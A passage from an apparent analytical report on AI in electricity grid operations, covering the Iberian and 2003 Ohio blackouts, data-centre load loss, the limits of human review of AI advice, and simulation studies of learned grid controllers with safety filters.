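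According to EPRI's review, the voltage on the 400-kilovolt side was probably still within limits during the first disconnections. But it had risen so quickly (in places by more than 15 kilovolts in 30 seconds) that the transformers' automatic adjustment may not have kept up, leaving the voltage on the 220-kilovolt side too high. If so, a controller that monitored only the 400-kilovolt grid would not have detected the condition that started the cascade. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, which emphasizes weaknesses in the grid operator's voltage control. The European panel identified problems with both the grid's voltage control and the generators' settings.

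The last automatic defence also worked as designed, disconnecting customers as the frequency fell. This is the right response to a shortage of generation, but it also reduces the load on the lines, and EPRI notes that it may have made the overvoltage worse. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) points out that the problem was not simply too much renewable energy or too little inertia from spinning generators. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, whereas more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe.

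The panel's recommendations are voluntary, and several call for more automation. The panel wants wind and solar plants to adjust their reactive power in response to voltage wherever possible, and grid operators to switch shunt reactors automatically. It also asks Spain to adopt the 420-kilovolt limit, operators to check generators' protection settings, and planners to prepare emergency schemes for fast changes in voltage. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had already asked for dynamic voltage control from all generation and a review of overvoltage settings.

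### Data centres that leave together

On 22 July 2026, data centres drawing nearly 3,900 megawatts in northern Virginia switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance on the transmission network. PJM, which operates the grid there and in much of the eastern United States, describes it as the largest such transfer in its history (PJM, 2026). It was more than twice the 1,500-megawatt loss that MRO reported. The sudden drop in demand left the grid with too much generation, and frequency and voltage jumped. PJM (2026) reported in September that its operators and those at Dominion, the local utility, rebalanced the system without a blackout.

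Nothing in PJM's account suggests that AI software running in these buildings played a part. Data centres protect their computers with equipment that switches to backup power when the incoming supply leaves a set range. This is a sensible precaution for an individual owner, since a computer that loses power may lose work and the building has generators. It is natural to infer that many sites left the grid at the same time because they had similar settings, but PJM did not identify the settings involved in July in its announcements.

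PJM serves around 10 gigawatts of large computing loads, which it defines as sites of 50 megawatts or more. If all the data centres that transferred in July were of that size, the grid lost nearly 40% of this load at once. PJM forecasts up to 30 gigawatts of additions by 2030, which would bring the total to as much as 40 gigawatts. Losing the same share of that total would remove almost 16 gigawatts.

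On 4 May 2026, NERC issued an alert at its highest level, requiring grid companies to take seven actions on how they model, study and protect against these loads, according to Utility Dive's *Reliability*. The deadline was 3 August, 12 days after the Virginia event. Patel (2026), in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, reported in mid-July that FERC, the US federal energy regulator, had also ordered NERC to draw up mandatory standards. The standards passed their final industry ballot in October and cover qualifying data centres, AI facilities and cryptocurrency operations, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*.

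NERC and PJM then sent separate proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). PJM's proposal, filed on 16 November, would require large computing loads to stay connected through specified disturbances in voltage and frequency. The rules would take effect on 16 January 2027. New sites would have to show compliance before connecting, and existing ones would have a year to adapt. PJM believes these requirements would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them.

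### Why shared settings are worse than they look

A simple calculation shows how much it matters whether devices act together. Suppose 40 data centres draw 100 megawatts each, and each has a 10% chance of disconnecting during a given voltage dip. The average loss is 40 × 100 × 0.1 = 400 megawatts. If the sites respond independently, the standard deviation is

100 × √(40 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 190 megawatts

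and the loss exceeds 1,000 megawatts in only about 0.15% of dips. If all 40 have the same threshold and see the same dip, the average is still 400 megawatts, but the grid loses all 4,000 in one dip out of ten and nothing in the others.

The N-1 criterion offers little protection here. Forty sites that share a threshold behave like a single very large element, but planners are unlikely to simulate their combined loss. Spain's wind and solar plants had the same weakness, because many units ran in the same control mode and disconnected at similar voltages.

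If a supplier installs the same trained model in hundreds of batteries, they will respond alike whenever they receive similar inputs, such as similar voltages or a common electricity price. The point at which a neural network changes its action may be much harder to find than a threshold listed on a settings sheet, and it may change with the next update.

Common settings can also make the grid safer. PJM's proposed common rule should do so because sites would all stay connected through an ordinary disturbance. But in a disturbance severe enough to exceed the required range, many sites could still disconnect at the same time unless their owners set different disconnection thresholds beyond that range.

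### Whether a learned controller would have done better

The Ohio blackout is the strongest case for AI. FirstEnergy's system was still collecting good data, and a program trained to recognise a lost line could have raised the alarm at 15:05, an hour before Sammis–Star tripped. It might also have connected the breaker signals, falling voltages and phone calls. People in several control rooms each had only part of this information.

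An AI model's value would have depended on where it ran and what data it used. On FirstEnergy's servers, it would have stopped at 14:54 with everything else. If it had used the alarm log as an input, it would have received no alarms after 14:14 and might have classified conditions as normal. A model fed by MISO's state estimator would have been affected by that program's failure. Much simpler software could have done part of the job. A few lines of code that sent a test alarm every minute and telephoned a supervisor when it failed to arrive would have exposed the alarm failure before FirstEnergy lost any of its three lines.

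Weather-based AI line ratings would have caught one error. FirstEnergy had calculated emergency ratings for many of its lines by assuming a cooling wind of 1.9 metres per second, but parts of the Akron area had at most 0.6 that afternoon. Even a perfect rating would not have kept the Harding–Chamberlin line from tripping. The line was loaded to only 44% of its rating, so it would not have sagged dangerously even in still air, and it tripped because FirstEnergy had not cut down a tree.

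In Spain, the warning signs lasted two hours. EPRI regards large, rapid voltage swings as a precursor of instability. Operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. Control-room analysis tools typically run every 5 or 10 minutes, so rapid switching can outpace them. A learned controller could have evaluated each action sooner and considered its effect on both voltage and the oscillations.

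Whether an AI controller would have chosen better than the operators depends on its training. A policy rewarded only for damping oscillations would probably have learned to cut exports and reconnect lines, as the operators did. Europe had never had a blackout of this kind, so historical data contained no example. Developers could have simulated the cascade, but a digital twin built from the official rules would have kept plants connected at voltages where some of them tripped. It would also have lacked measurements from most rooftop solar panels, which grid operators could neither see nor control. The simulation might therefore not have shown that cutting exports and reconnecting lines was dangerous.

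Any controller is also limited by the equipment it can operate. Even a perfect forecast at 12:32 would have helped little, because a person still had to switch each reactor by hand. Once engineers automate the reactors, a fixed rule that connects them as the voltage rises may be enough, and it is far easier to test than a neural network. AI is more useful earlier in the morning, for choosing which power stations to keep running and how much reactive power to hold in reserve.

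### The absence of AI from blackout investigations

Neither the North American task force nor the European panel named AI control as a cause, and no official investigation of a major blackout appears to have done so. The February 2025 outage that hit more than 90% of Chile's population did involve a software malfunction, but it occurred in conventional protection systems.

The absence of known blackouts caused by AI is weak evidence that AI control is safe, because operators have used so little of it, as the survey cited by CSIS indicates. Suppose conventional control led to one major blackout a year worldwide, and AI ran 1% of the world's grids at five times the risk. We would then expect 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 AI blackouts a year, or one every 20 years. A few years without one would therefore be likely even if AI were considerably more dangerous than conventional control.

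Investigators might also overlook a contribution from AI. EPRI notes that none of the reports it reviewed documents which decision-support tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed. The panel could not explain why small wind and solar units totaling 208 megawatts reduced their output or disconnected in the last minute and a half. Some plants had been raising and cutting production that morning as prices crossed zero. The published causes cover how those changes affected voltage, but not the software that ordered them.

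A faulty forecast would be especially easy for investigators to miss as a cause. In the four days up to the 2003 blackout, several large Midwestern operators repeatedly underestimated demand. The task force treated this as background because the grid was still secure at 15:05 on the day of the blackout. If an AI forecaster made the same error today, investigators could reasonably treat it as background too, and they would then not list AI among the causes.

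## What utilities let AI do, and how operators use its advice

In late 2026, most utility AI predicts a quantity, ranks a list or drafts a recommendation, and a person or a conventional program then acts on the result. Aguirre and Skinner, in *AI In Grid Operations*, a market study from the analyst firm Verdantix, find that use is growing fast in forecasting, equipment monitoring and system planning but remains limited in real-time autonomous control, which they attribute to security, regulatory and operational risks. AI's limited role in control is probably one reason blackout investigators have not named it as a cause. It also means that the safety of most deployed AI depends on what people do with its output.

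### What the surveys measure

More than two in five utilities use AI for predictive maintenance, outage management and demand management, according to IBM's *Utilities in the AI era*. Among Deloitte's respondents, 35% to 52% had deployed AI for maintenance, depending on the task, compared with 32% to 37% for planning and design. The International Energy Agency survey cited in the first section showed a much wider gap between asset planning and daily operations.

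The three surveys define their categories differently, so their percentages are not comparable. IBM and Deloitte also both sell AI services to utilities. More importantly for judging safety, none of the percentages shows how many systems can act without approval, because "use" can mean a model that scores transformers once a year or one whose output goes straight into a switching program.

In some places, poor data may limit AI more than caution does. *From Meters to Machine Learning* (Subramaniam, 2026), a survey of electricity distributors in the Indian states of Tamil Nadu and Odisha, found that results at scale will depend on digital infrastructure, data that different systems can share, and in-house skills.

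### Forecasts and ranked lists

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, is exploring AI models that would forecast spare capacity across much of the western United States. Its staff compare these models with classical forecasting methods before drawing conclusions, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's account of a 2026 conference panel. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, which supplies CAISO's AI software. The classical methods could also serve as a fallback if the AI models do badly. A capacity forecast doesn't control equipment, but a wrong one can still do harm. If it overstates spare capacity by 2,000 megawatts, planners may let a power station close for repairs on a day when the grid needs it.

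Maintenance software has a similar influence. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data for managing vegetation near its lines, and Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI to spot potential equipment problems, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. People still decide whether to send a crew. Speakers at an industry panel covered in T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* argued that utilities must first understand why the software flagged a defect.

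That check covers only the items near the top of the list. Suppose a utility can inspect 50 of 1,000 line sections this month and takes the 50 that its software ranks highest. Its engineers can reject any of those 50 after looking at the evidence, but in practice the ranking alone rules out inspecting the other 950 this month. The simplest safeguard is to keep inspecting every section on a fixed cycle and to add a few randomly chosen low-ranked sections each month to find out what the software misses.

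### Checking outage requests in California

CAISO also has one of the best-documented AI tools for advising operators, called Genie, which checks requests to take lines and generators out of service. The plan described in Energy Central's *California is set to become the first US state to manage power* is less dramatic than the headline suggests, because grid operators use "outage" for any equipment out of service, including for planned maintenance.

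Errors in outage requests can be dangerous because the information goes into later reliability studies. In 2003, one line wrongly shown as in service disabled MISO's state estimator. Khuhro reports that CAISO's reviewers receive more than 500 new generation requests and 200 new transmission requests a day, with about 3,000 outages active at any time. Reviewing each day's outages takes around 40 hours of staff time, or roughly three and a half minutes per request.

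Genie consists of several language-model agents. Each night, one compares the next day's requests with past ones, checks the modelling and market effects, and flags anomalies. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites the documents it used. A third monitors critical outages and sends alerts as conditions change. In CAISO's own account of the pilot, *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write that the AI only advises and operators make the final decision. Energy Central, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, suggested that the tool could eventually trigger decisions to reroute power in real time. The CAISO account contains no such plan, and under the process it describes, any new capability must go through testing, review and executive approval.

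The tool is now in production. Each night it analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, and staff can look up a procedure in seconds instead of minutes. Khuhro gives no figures for how many faulty requests the tool misses or how many sound ones it flags, which a safety case would need. If the tool fails, reviewers can go back to reading the requests themselves, as long as CAISO still has enough people who do this regularly.

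### Battery bidding and automatic control

Battery trading leaves much less room for people to approve each decision. Markets such as those in California and Australia issue dispatch instructions every five minutes, or 288 a day for each battery. Someone responsible for 20 batteries would have to consider 5,760 instructions a day. Owners therefore control the software mainly by setting limits beforehand, such as a minimum state of charge or a maximum number of cycles per day, and the software bids freely within them. If its commands exceed the battery's safe operating limits, the battery management system can still disconnect the cells. But that system does not check whether the plant can deliver the services it has sold, which was the problem at the Hornsdale battery in South Australia.

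Power grids have long used closed-loop control. Automatic generation control, for example, uses a fixed formula that engineers can check by hand. Utilities are much more hesitant to use a learned policy instead. An AI forecast with no formal authority over equipment can still limit what automatic generation control can do, for instance by changing how many generators are running and able to respond.

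### Whether anyone can reconstruct a decision

Limits on authority are hard to enforce if nobody can find out later what the AI did. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done, or why. This is one person's judgement, but it fits Wilden's finding that uneven or unauditable outputs are holding back deployment.

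A useful record would need to include the input data at the time, the model version, any documents the software retrieved, its recommendation and what the operator did next. Running the model again later is a poor substitute, because language models usually have some randomness built in, so the same question can produce a different answer, and the live data will have changed. EE Power, in a commentary on an Arizona regulatory case about AI, argues that utilities should not be able to use "proprietary" software as an excuse for failing to explain a decision. Standards and laws also require some record-keeping and oversight, which a later section covers.

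On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into the use of AI by electricity, gas and water utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Utilities had 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it. The commission will compare those policies with commonly accepted governance frameworks. It is worried about fabricated answers, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", among other risks to critical infrastructure.

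The commission's definition of an AI system includes software that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". This is broad enough to cover a forecasting model that affects operations indirectly, but an inventory based on it could list a customer-service chatbot alongside a program that switches equipment. To find out how much authority each system has, the commission would also need to know which outputs take effect without approval and what happens when the system stops. Reviewing written policies won't show whether staff follow them on a night shift.

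### The Genesis Mission and control rooms

The US government is funding work on faster AI advice. Its Genesis Mission is a research programme meant to double American scientific productivity with AI, and in July 2026 the Department of Energy announced nearly 300 projects under it (Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026)). The department hopes to make grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster in planning, connecting new customers, operations and security.

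Some of this work is for control rooms. KJZZ (2026) reports that a team led by Arizona State University will build an AI that quickly assesses stresses such as extreme weather or changing demand and offers operators solutions. Argonne National Laboratory's GridMind, from a related part of the programme, uses language models to reason across several grid analysis tools and recommend actions. Its developers say it does not replace operators. A $14.2 million project will mainly help planners, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid*. The goal is a model that can simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours.

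Three of the 48 entries on the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) project list concern the behaviour of the power grid. They deal with fast electrical transients, resilience, and uncertainty in planning and operations. Two other titles mention autonomous operation, both for nuclear reactors. None of these descriptions mentions letting an AI operate the grid by itself, though titles are weak evidence of what a project will end up doing.

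The department also funds an AI tool that adds context to control-room alarms and runs on the utility's premises. Slides by Choi of NLR, another national laboratory, describe the tool. It has the same possible benefits and dangers as the alarm-ranking software discussed after the Elkhorn fire.

Faster analysis also makes the operator's review a larger share of the total time. Suppose an analysis takes ten minutes and the operator needs two minutes to consider the result. If the analysis becomes 100 times faster, the total falls from 12 minutes to 2.1, which is less than six times faster. Almost any further gain would require the operator to spend less time on each recommendation or not be consulted at all.

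### Why approval by a person is a weak safeguard

In the Iberian blackout, about 90 seconds passed between the first losses of generation and the collapse. An operator who received a correct recommendation halfway through would have had 45 seconds to read it, compare it with other information and carry it out. When events move that fast, requiring approval either delays the action until it is useless or leads the operator to approve it without checking.

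When there is more time, the trouble is that the advice is usually right. OATI cites the remark that 99% accuracy would be a triumph in targeted marketing but a catastrophic failure rate in power system operations (OATI). With 700 requests a day, as at CAISO, 99% accuracy would mean seven wrong assessments daily. The number that get past the reviewers is

errors missed per day = requests × error rate × (1 − share of errors that reviewers catch)

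Suppose an AI tool makes 700 assessments a day and 1% of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors, 700 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.7 errors get through each day. Now suppose the developer cuts the error rate to 0.2%, and reviewers see errors so rarely that they check less carefully and catch only 40% of them. Then 700 × 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.84 errors get through each day, which is more than before even though the AI makes one-fifth as many. These numbers are invented, and a real improvement might well outweigh the loss of attention. But a utility can't tell whether it has unless it measures what share of the errors its reviewers catch.

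Before the 2003 blackout, operators in FirstEnergy's control room relied on an alarm system that had stopped working. They worked without alarms for almost an hour and a half before one of them told the computer staff, and in the meantime they dismissed a neighbouring utility's phone call about a tripped line. This shows that experienced staff can take the absence of alarms as evidence that nothing is wrong, even when a person is telling them otherwise, although a single blackout cannot show how often this happens or how much training would help.

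An AI that checks requests can fail silently in the same way. The panel Khuhro describes was asked how to deal with critical events that a model misses. It recommended comparing the model's output with classical methods, validating each use separately, and keeping people involved as a second line of defence. The first two make sense, but the third works only if people look at cases the AI has not flagged, because the events it missed won't be in its list of warnings.

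One remedy is to plant known errors. If a utility slips 100 faulty requests into the normal stream over several months and the reviewers catch 80, it can roughly estimate how much protection they provide. It must remove the planted requests before they reach any live system. Reviewers could also assess some requests before seeing the AI's opinion, to keep up the skills they will need when the AI fails. Both measures take up some of the time the software was bought to save.

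### Whether AI should stay advisory

The main argument for keeping AI advisory is that its errors are hard to recognise. In an opinion column, *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid*, Knuckey (2026) quotes Yuriy Yuzifovich of the software company GlobalLogic on tools that answer questions from a utility's own documents. Such a tool usually gets the answer right, but "when it doesn't, you don't know when." Knuckey adds that if staff have to verify every answer, the tool no longer saves any work. This is a problem for supporters of advisory use, because the safest form of advice, in which staff check every answer, may not be worth paying for.

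Knuckey would require the AI to give the same answer whenever it gets the same question under the same conditions, to work from structured knowledge, to indicate when it lacks the information to answer, and to let users trace its reasoning back to the source documents. In one demonstration, an operator told an AI to open a disconnector (a switch that is not meant to interrupt a heavy current) in a simulated substation. The system rejected the command because the circuit breaker had to open first. It had taken this rule from the utility's written procedure, without a programmer coding it.

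The refusal is the right behaviour, but conventional interlocks can do the same thing. Situations that the procedure doesn't cover or that the software has misread are a harder test. Consistency would not help in those situations either, because a system that always gives the same answer will repeat a wrong one at every substation where it runs. Most of the experts Knuckey quotes also work for companies that sell this kind of technology.

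Supporters of more automation point to the speed and complexity of the modern grid. Data centres can change their demand almost instantly, and an expert quoted by PNNL (2026) argues that people cannot keep up, so control rooms need automated tools, including AI. In E&E News' *AI could make power grid more efficient — if utilities can persuade regulators*, some advocates also blame regulators, saying a pattern of rejections has discouraged utilities from trying new technology.

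But the PNNL expert would keep the operator, using the tools to sort the data into something "the human can then use to make an informed decision." Better-sorted data will not make a human fast enough to respond to an event that is over in seconds. For such events, the need for speed supports automatic control, and automatic devices already run the fastest layers, as the first section explained. The need for speed alone doesn't justify replacing a fixed rule there with a learned controller. That choice depends on whether the learned controller performs better and whether engineers can test it as thoroughly.

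The two camps disagree more about dispatch, where decisions take minutes. A person can still approve a single action at that speed, but perhaps not hundreds of connected ones. A reasonable compromise is for people to approve limits in advance and let software act within them, as battery owners do with bidding. An AI might be allowed to move a battery's output up or down by at most 20 megawatts, as long as a separate program confirms that the grid still meets the N-1 criterion. A person would have to approve larger changes. The utility could widen the limits as evidence accumulates and narrow them if something goes wrong unexpectedly. Much of the safety of this arrangement would depend on the separate program, so it must not rely on the same faulty data as the AI.

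### Gartner's forecast of a shutdown by 2028

The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicted in February that misconfigured AI in cyber-physical systems "will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country" by 2028. The release gives no probability, past incident, data or method, and refers readers to a report for clients. It also does not define how large or long a shutdown would have to be to count. "Critical infrastructure" covers much more than electricity, so the prediction could come true without any effect on a power grid.

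Gartner's main example is a predictive model that misclassifies demand as instability and needlessly disconnects customers across whole regions. Gartner introduces the example by stating, without a source, that modern power networks rely on AI to balance generation and consumption in real time. This is hard to reconcile with Aguirre and Skinner's finding that autonomous real-time control remains limited. AI does contribute forecasts to balancing, but a forecast can disconnect customers only if somebody has connected it to the switching without an adequate check.

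A small calculation shows how strong the prediction is. If such shutdowns happen independently at an average rate of r per year, the chance of at least one between the release and the end of 2028 is about

1 − e^(−2.9r)

For this chance to exceed 50%, r must be at least 0.24, or about one shutdown every four years. For a 95% chance, r must be about one shutdown a year. The invented example in the previous section gave 0.05 AI blackouts a year, which would make the chance about 13%. Including water, transport and other infrastructure would raise it, as would rapid growth in autonomous control, but Gartner offers no figures for either.

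The predicted cause is more credible than the predicted date. Gartner's analyst Wam Voster imagines the cause as "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal." Bad settings have already contributed to grid failures without AI, as wrong protection settings at some Spanish power plants did in 2025.

Gartner recommends an override that only authorised operators can use, tests of every update on a full digital twin, and monitoring with a way to reverse bad changes. An override helps only if someone notices the fault in time and conventional control is ready to take over. Tests on a digital twin would catch a misplaced decimal in the AI's own settings, but they could miss the same mistake in a power plant's protection settings if the twin models the plant as following the rules.

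## Simulation tests of learned grid control with a safety filter

Utilities rarely let a learned policy operate equipment, so most evidence about how such a policy would behave comes from simulated grids. Researchers can black out a simulated grid thousands of times and replay the same day with a different controller. They can also add a safety filter to the policy and measure how much it helps. This comes close to testing the compromise suggested in the previous section, in which software can take any action that passes a separate program's safety check.

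### How a policy learns to relieve an overloaded line

Much of this research uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, the French transmission operator. Simulated time usually advances in five-minute steps. At each step, the controller receives an observation, which typically includes each line's loading, each generator's output, customers' demand and how the grid is connected, and then picks an action.

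*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a set of test problems designed with grid operators, describes two main kinds of action. Switching changes the routes power can take, either by disconnecting or reconnecting a line or by splitting a substation into two parts that no longer exchange power directly. Redispatch changes how much the power stations produce. Switching costs almost nothing, while redispatch costs money because it disrupts the generators' plans. However, switching can involve a very large number of choices. A substation that connects a total of seven lines, generators and customers offers 55 switching actions, and some substations in the larger test grids have over 65,000 possible arrangements.

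After each action the simulator computes the new flows and a reward. In RL2Grid the reward is, in essence,

reward = α × survival + β × spare line capacity − η × cost

with weights α, β and η that the developer sets. An episode is one run of the simulator, up to a month long, and training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run. The episode ends early if supply cannot meet demand or if part of the grid becomes cut off. Researchers usually report survival, the share of the episode that the grid completes before such a collapse.

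Survival is a lenient score because a policy could repeatedly overload lines for five minutes at a time and still score 100%. According to Grid2Op's *Parameters*, the simulator by default disconnects a line after two steps above its limit, or immediately if the flow goes far above it. Marchesini and colleagues point out that real operators make every effort to prevent overheating.

### From the competitions to the results of 2025 and 2026

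Grid2Op became the basis of the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions, held between 2019 and 2023. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) traces how the winning methods changed. In an early entry, the controller did nothing until a line came close to its limit, and every later solution kept this threshold. The 2022 winner borrowed from AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. The 2023 winner used a more conventional learned policy with hand-written rules around it. Programs without reinforcement learning finished in the top three several times.

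Marchesini and colleagues trained a standard algorithm to control a grid of 14 substations. When it could act at every step, it kept the grid running for only 7% of the month. That rose to 86% when they made it do nothing while all lines were below 95% of their limits. Unnecessary actions presumably caused most of the collapses.

Zetto and colleagues report the best result on a grid of this size. When a line reaches 98% of its limit, their controller simulates up to 250 continuations and chooses the action that keeps the grid running longest. It kept the grid running for an average of 98.43% of 8,064 steps, compared with 91.8% for the best policy without a search and 10.5% for doing nothing.

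The paper describes the benchmark as effectively solved, but the score would be poor for a real grid. If the failed runs ended halfway through on average, the 1.57% missing from a perfect score means that about 3% of the runs collapsed. This is one simulated month in 32, or a blackout roughly every two and a half years. The score also overstates typical performance, because it averages the best result reached during each of four training runs. The best-performing reward function only gave the controller 1 point for every step in which the grid still operated, so the controller had no incentive to avoid a brief overload.

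Larger grids are much harder to control. None of the standard algorithms that Marchesini and colleagues tested kept grids with 36 or 118 substations running for more than 29% of the month, even with help from hand-written rules. These were general-purpose algorithms with at most 48 hours of computing, so specialised ones should do better. But real transmission networks can have thousands of nodes. Their benchmark, RL2Grid, also uses synthetic data and doesn't test the N-1 criterion exhaustively.

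### What the filter does at each step

Early competition entries already simulated a few promising actions before choosing one. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, puts this check in a separate component that can overrule the policy. (Similar filters can enforce a battery's charge limits.) At each step:

1. The policy proposes an action.
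2. A simulator predicts the loading of every line one step later if the action goes ahead.
3. If the highest predicted loading is 1 or less, the filter lets the action through.
4. If not, the filter rejects it and runs the same test on a short list of prepared alternatives.
5. Of those that pass, the filter picks the one that differs from the proposal in the fewest controls.

Suppose, for example, that power plants A and B supply a city, C, over a triangle of three lines with equal impedance. A produces 60 megawatts, B produces 150 and the city uses 210. Two-thirds of each plant's output takes the direct line to the city, and one-third goes by way of the other plant. Line A–C therefore carries 40 + 50 = 90 megawatts, and line B–C carries 100 + 20 = 120. The two flows on line A–B oppose each other, which leaves 50 − 20 = 30. The limits are 80 megawatts for A–C, 160 for B–C and 100 for A–B,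 so A–C is overloaded.

The policy proposes disconnecting the overloaded line. The filter predicts that all 210 megawatts would then flow through B–C, loading it to 1.31 times its limit, and rejects the proposal. It then tests the alternatives.

| Action | Loading of A–B | Loading of A–C | Loading of B–C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect A–C (the proposal) | 0.60 | – | 1.31 | Rejected |
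| Do nothing | 0.30 | 1.13 | 0.75 | Rejected |
| Disconnect B–C | 1.50 | 2.63 | – | Rejected |
| Disconnect A–B | – | 0.75 | 0.94 | Passes |
| Move 45 MW of production from A to B | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.84 | Passes |

Disconnecting A–B differs from the proposal in two controls, since A–C stays connected and A–B opens. Moving production differs in three, since A–C stays connected and both plants change their output. The filter therefore disconnects A–B. Each plant's power then flows to the city over its own line, which removes the overload without changing either plant's output.

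Half an hour later the city needs 15 megawatts more, and plant B supplies them. B–C is now at 165 ÷ 160 = 1.03. Reconnecting A–B would push A–C back up to 1.19, and disconnecting either of the other lines would cut off a power plant. Moving 10 megawatts of production from B to A would solve the problem, but a filter that can only switch lines has no safe action left. If it does nothing, the simulator disconnects B–C after two steps. That cuts off plant B, so the filter's original choice, which passed its test, leads to a blackout in which the city loses 165 of its 225 megawatts.

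### Malik's four controllers

Malik trained policies on Grid2Op's grid of 14 substations and 20 lines and compared two types, each with and without the safety filter. In the "flat" policy, a single neural network chooses grid actions directly. In the two-level policy, the upper level selects from a short list of switching actions and the lower level carries them out. Some tests also included random actions with the filter. Each episode lasted at most 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours at five minutes a step.

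| Conditions | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Rejections per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, normal | Flat policy | 164.3 | 0.92 | – |
| | Flat policy with filter | 187.6 | 0.89 | not given |
| | Random actions with filter | 102.1 | 0.96 | not given |
| Small grid, line outage | Flat policy | 50.35 | 1.21 | – |
| | Flat policy with filter | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
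| | Two-level policy with filter | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid, no retraining | Flat policy | 200.0 | 0.88 | – |
| | Filter only | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Two-level policy | 200.0 | 0.98 | – |
| | Two-level policy with filter | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The outage test gives the strongest evidence for the filter. After Malik forced a line out of service, the flat policy lasted about 50 steps without the filter and 158 with it, a large gain even with only 20 episodes. The two-level policy with the filter survived all 20 episodes.

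The filter can account for little of that last result, because it rejected the two-level policy's actions only about once every four episodes, or once in 800 steps. Malik doesn't report how this policy performed after an outage without the filter, which is the comparison needed to separate the policy's effect from the filter's. A variant with a different type of filter also survived every episode, and its filter rejected no actions.

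The results for normal conditions don't include a comparison with a controller that does nothing. In the tests by Zetto and colleagues, doing nothing kept a 14-substation grid running for 847 steps on average, more than four times the length of Malik's episodes. Their scenarios may have been easier, and the average could include many early collapses. Still, Malik's flat policy, at 164.3 steps, might have done worse than no controller. The filter may have helped mainly by blocking unnecessary actions.

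### Whether safety holds regardless of the policy

Safety with the filter varied with the policy, which contradicts Malik's claim that the filter enforces safety "independent of policy quality or training distribution". In normal conditions, the filter kept the grid running for 187.6 steps with the trained policy but only 102.1 with random actions. After an outage, the average peak loading was 1.14 with one policy and 0.85 with another.

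The figure of 1.14 also means that lines exceeded their limits, which the filter is meant to prevent. The likely explanation is that the outage itself overloaded a line before the controller could act, and that no available action brought the loading back below 1. Malik's formula selects the fallback from the set of safe actions, so it is undefined when that set is empty. The filter therefore guarantees only that, when a better action is available, it will not approve one that its simulator predicts will overload a line on the next step.

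How often a better action is available depends on the list of actions, which Malik describes in two ways. The main text includes redispatch and reconnecting lines. The appendix lists only doing nothing and disconnecting a single line, and says that the filter replaces every rejected action with doing nothing. The appendix also gives the threshold as 0.98 instead of 1. With the appendix's list, the controller in the three-line example could not fix the problem, because it could neither reconnect A–B nor change the plants' output. That list would also explain why random actions did so badly. Each disconnection might pass the test on its own, but the grid would keep losing lines with no way to reconnect them.

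Grid2Op's observations include planned maintenance but nothing that would help predict an unplanned outage. A filter that looks only one step ahead and tests only the intact grid can therefore approve an action that breaks the N-1 criterion.

Researchers could make the test stricter. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* gives sample code for simulating several actions in a row, and for repeating a test with demand up to 10% higher or with selected lines out of service. Checking the loss of each line in turn on a grid with 59 lines would take 60 power-flow calculations per candidate action instead of one. It would also reject far more actions, including every action in the three-line example, because the city needs line B–C whatever the controller does. A stricter filter needs a grid with more spare capacity or more ways to act, such as batteries or an agreement to cut some customers'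 demand.

The filter also depends on its simulator. Grid2Op's *Observation* warns that a predicted result can differ from what happens next, even with a perfect forecast. The program may calculate the prediction and the outcome by different methods, to imitate the gap between a model and a real grid. In one example, a generator can raise its output by at most 5 megawatts per step and is already scheduled to raise it by 2. It can add only 3 more, but a prediction made for the current step can treat the full 5 as available. Grid2Op's separate tool for testing actions under stress leaves out the automatic disconnection of overloaded lines and the waiting time before a controller can switch the same line again.

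On a real grid, a filter with a threshold of 0.98 would leave a 2% margin for all such errors. Errors in line ratings, like those in Ohio in 2003, could easily exceed that. False measurements are another danger, which later experiments with language-model agents examine.

### Transfer to a larger grid

Malik also ran the controllers on a larger grid without retraining them. The paper describes this grid as having 59 lines in one place and 118 buses (the nodes where lines meet) in another. Grid2Op's *Available environments* lists it as having 36 substations and 59 lines. It is a section of a 118-substation grid, which may explain the paper's figure of 118. The word "large" in its name refers to the amount of data, about 250 years' worth. The policies therefore moved to a grid with about two and a half times as many substations as the one they were trained on, not the eight times that 118 would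 imply.

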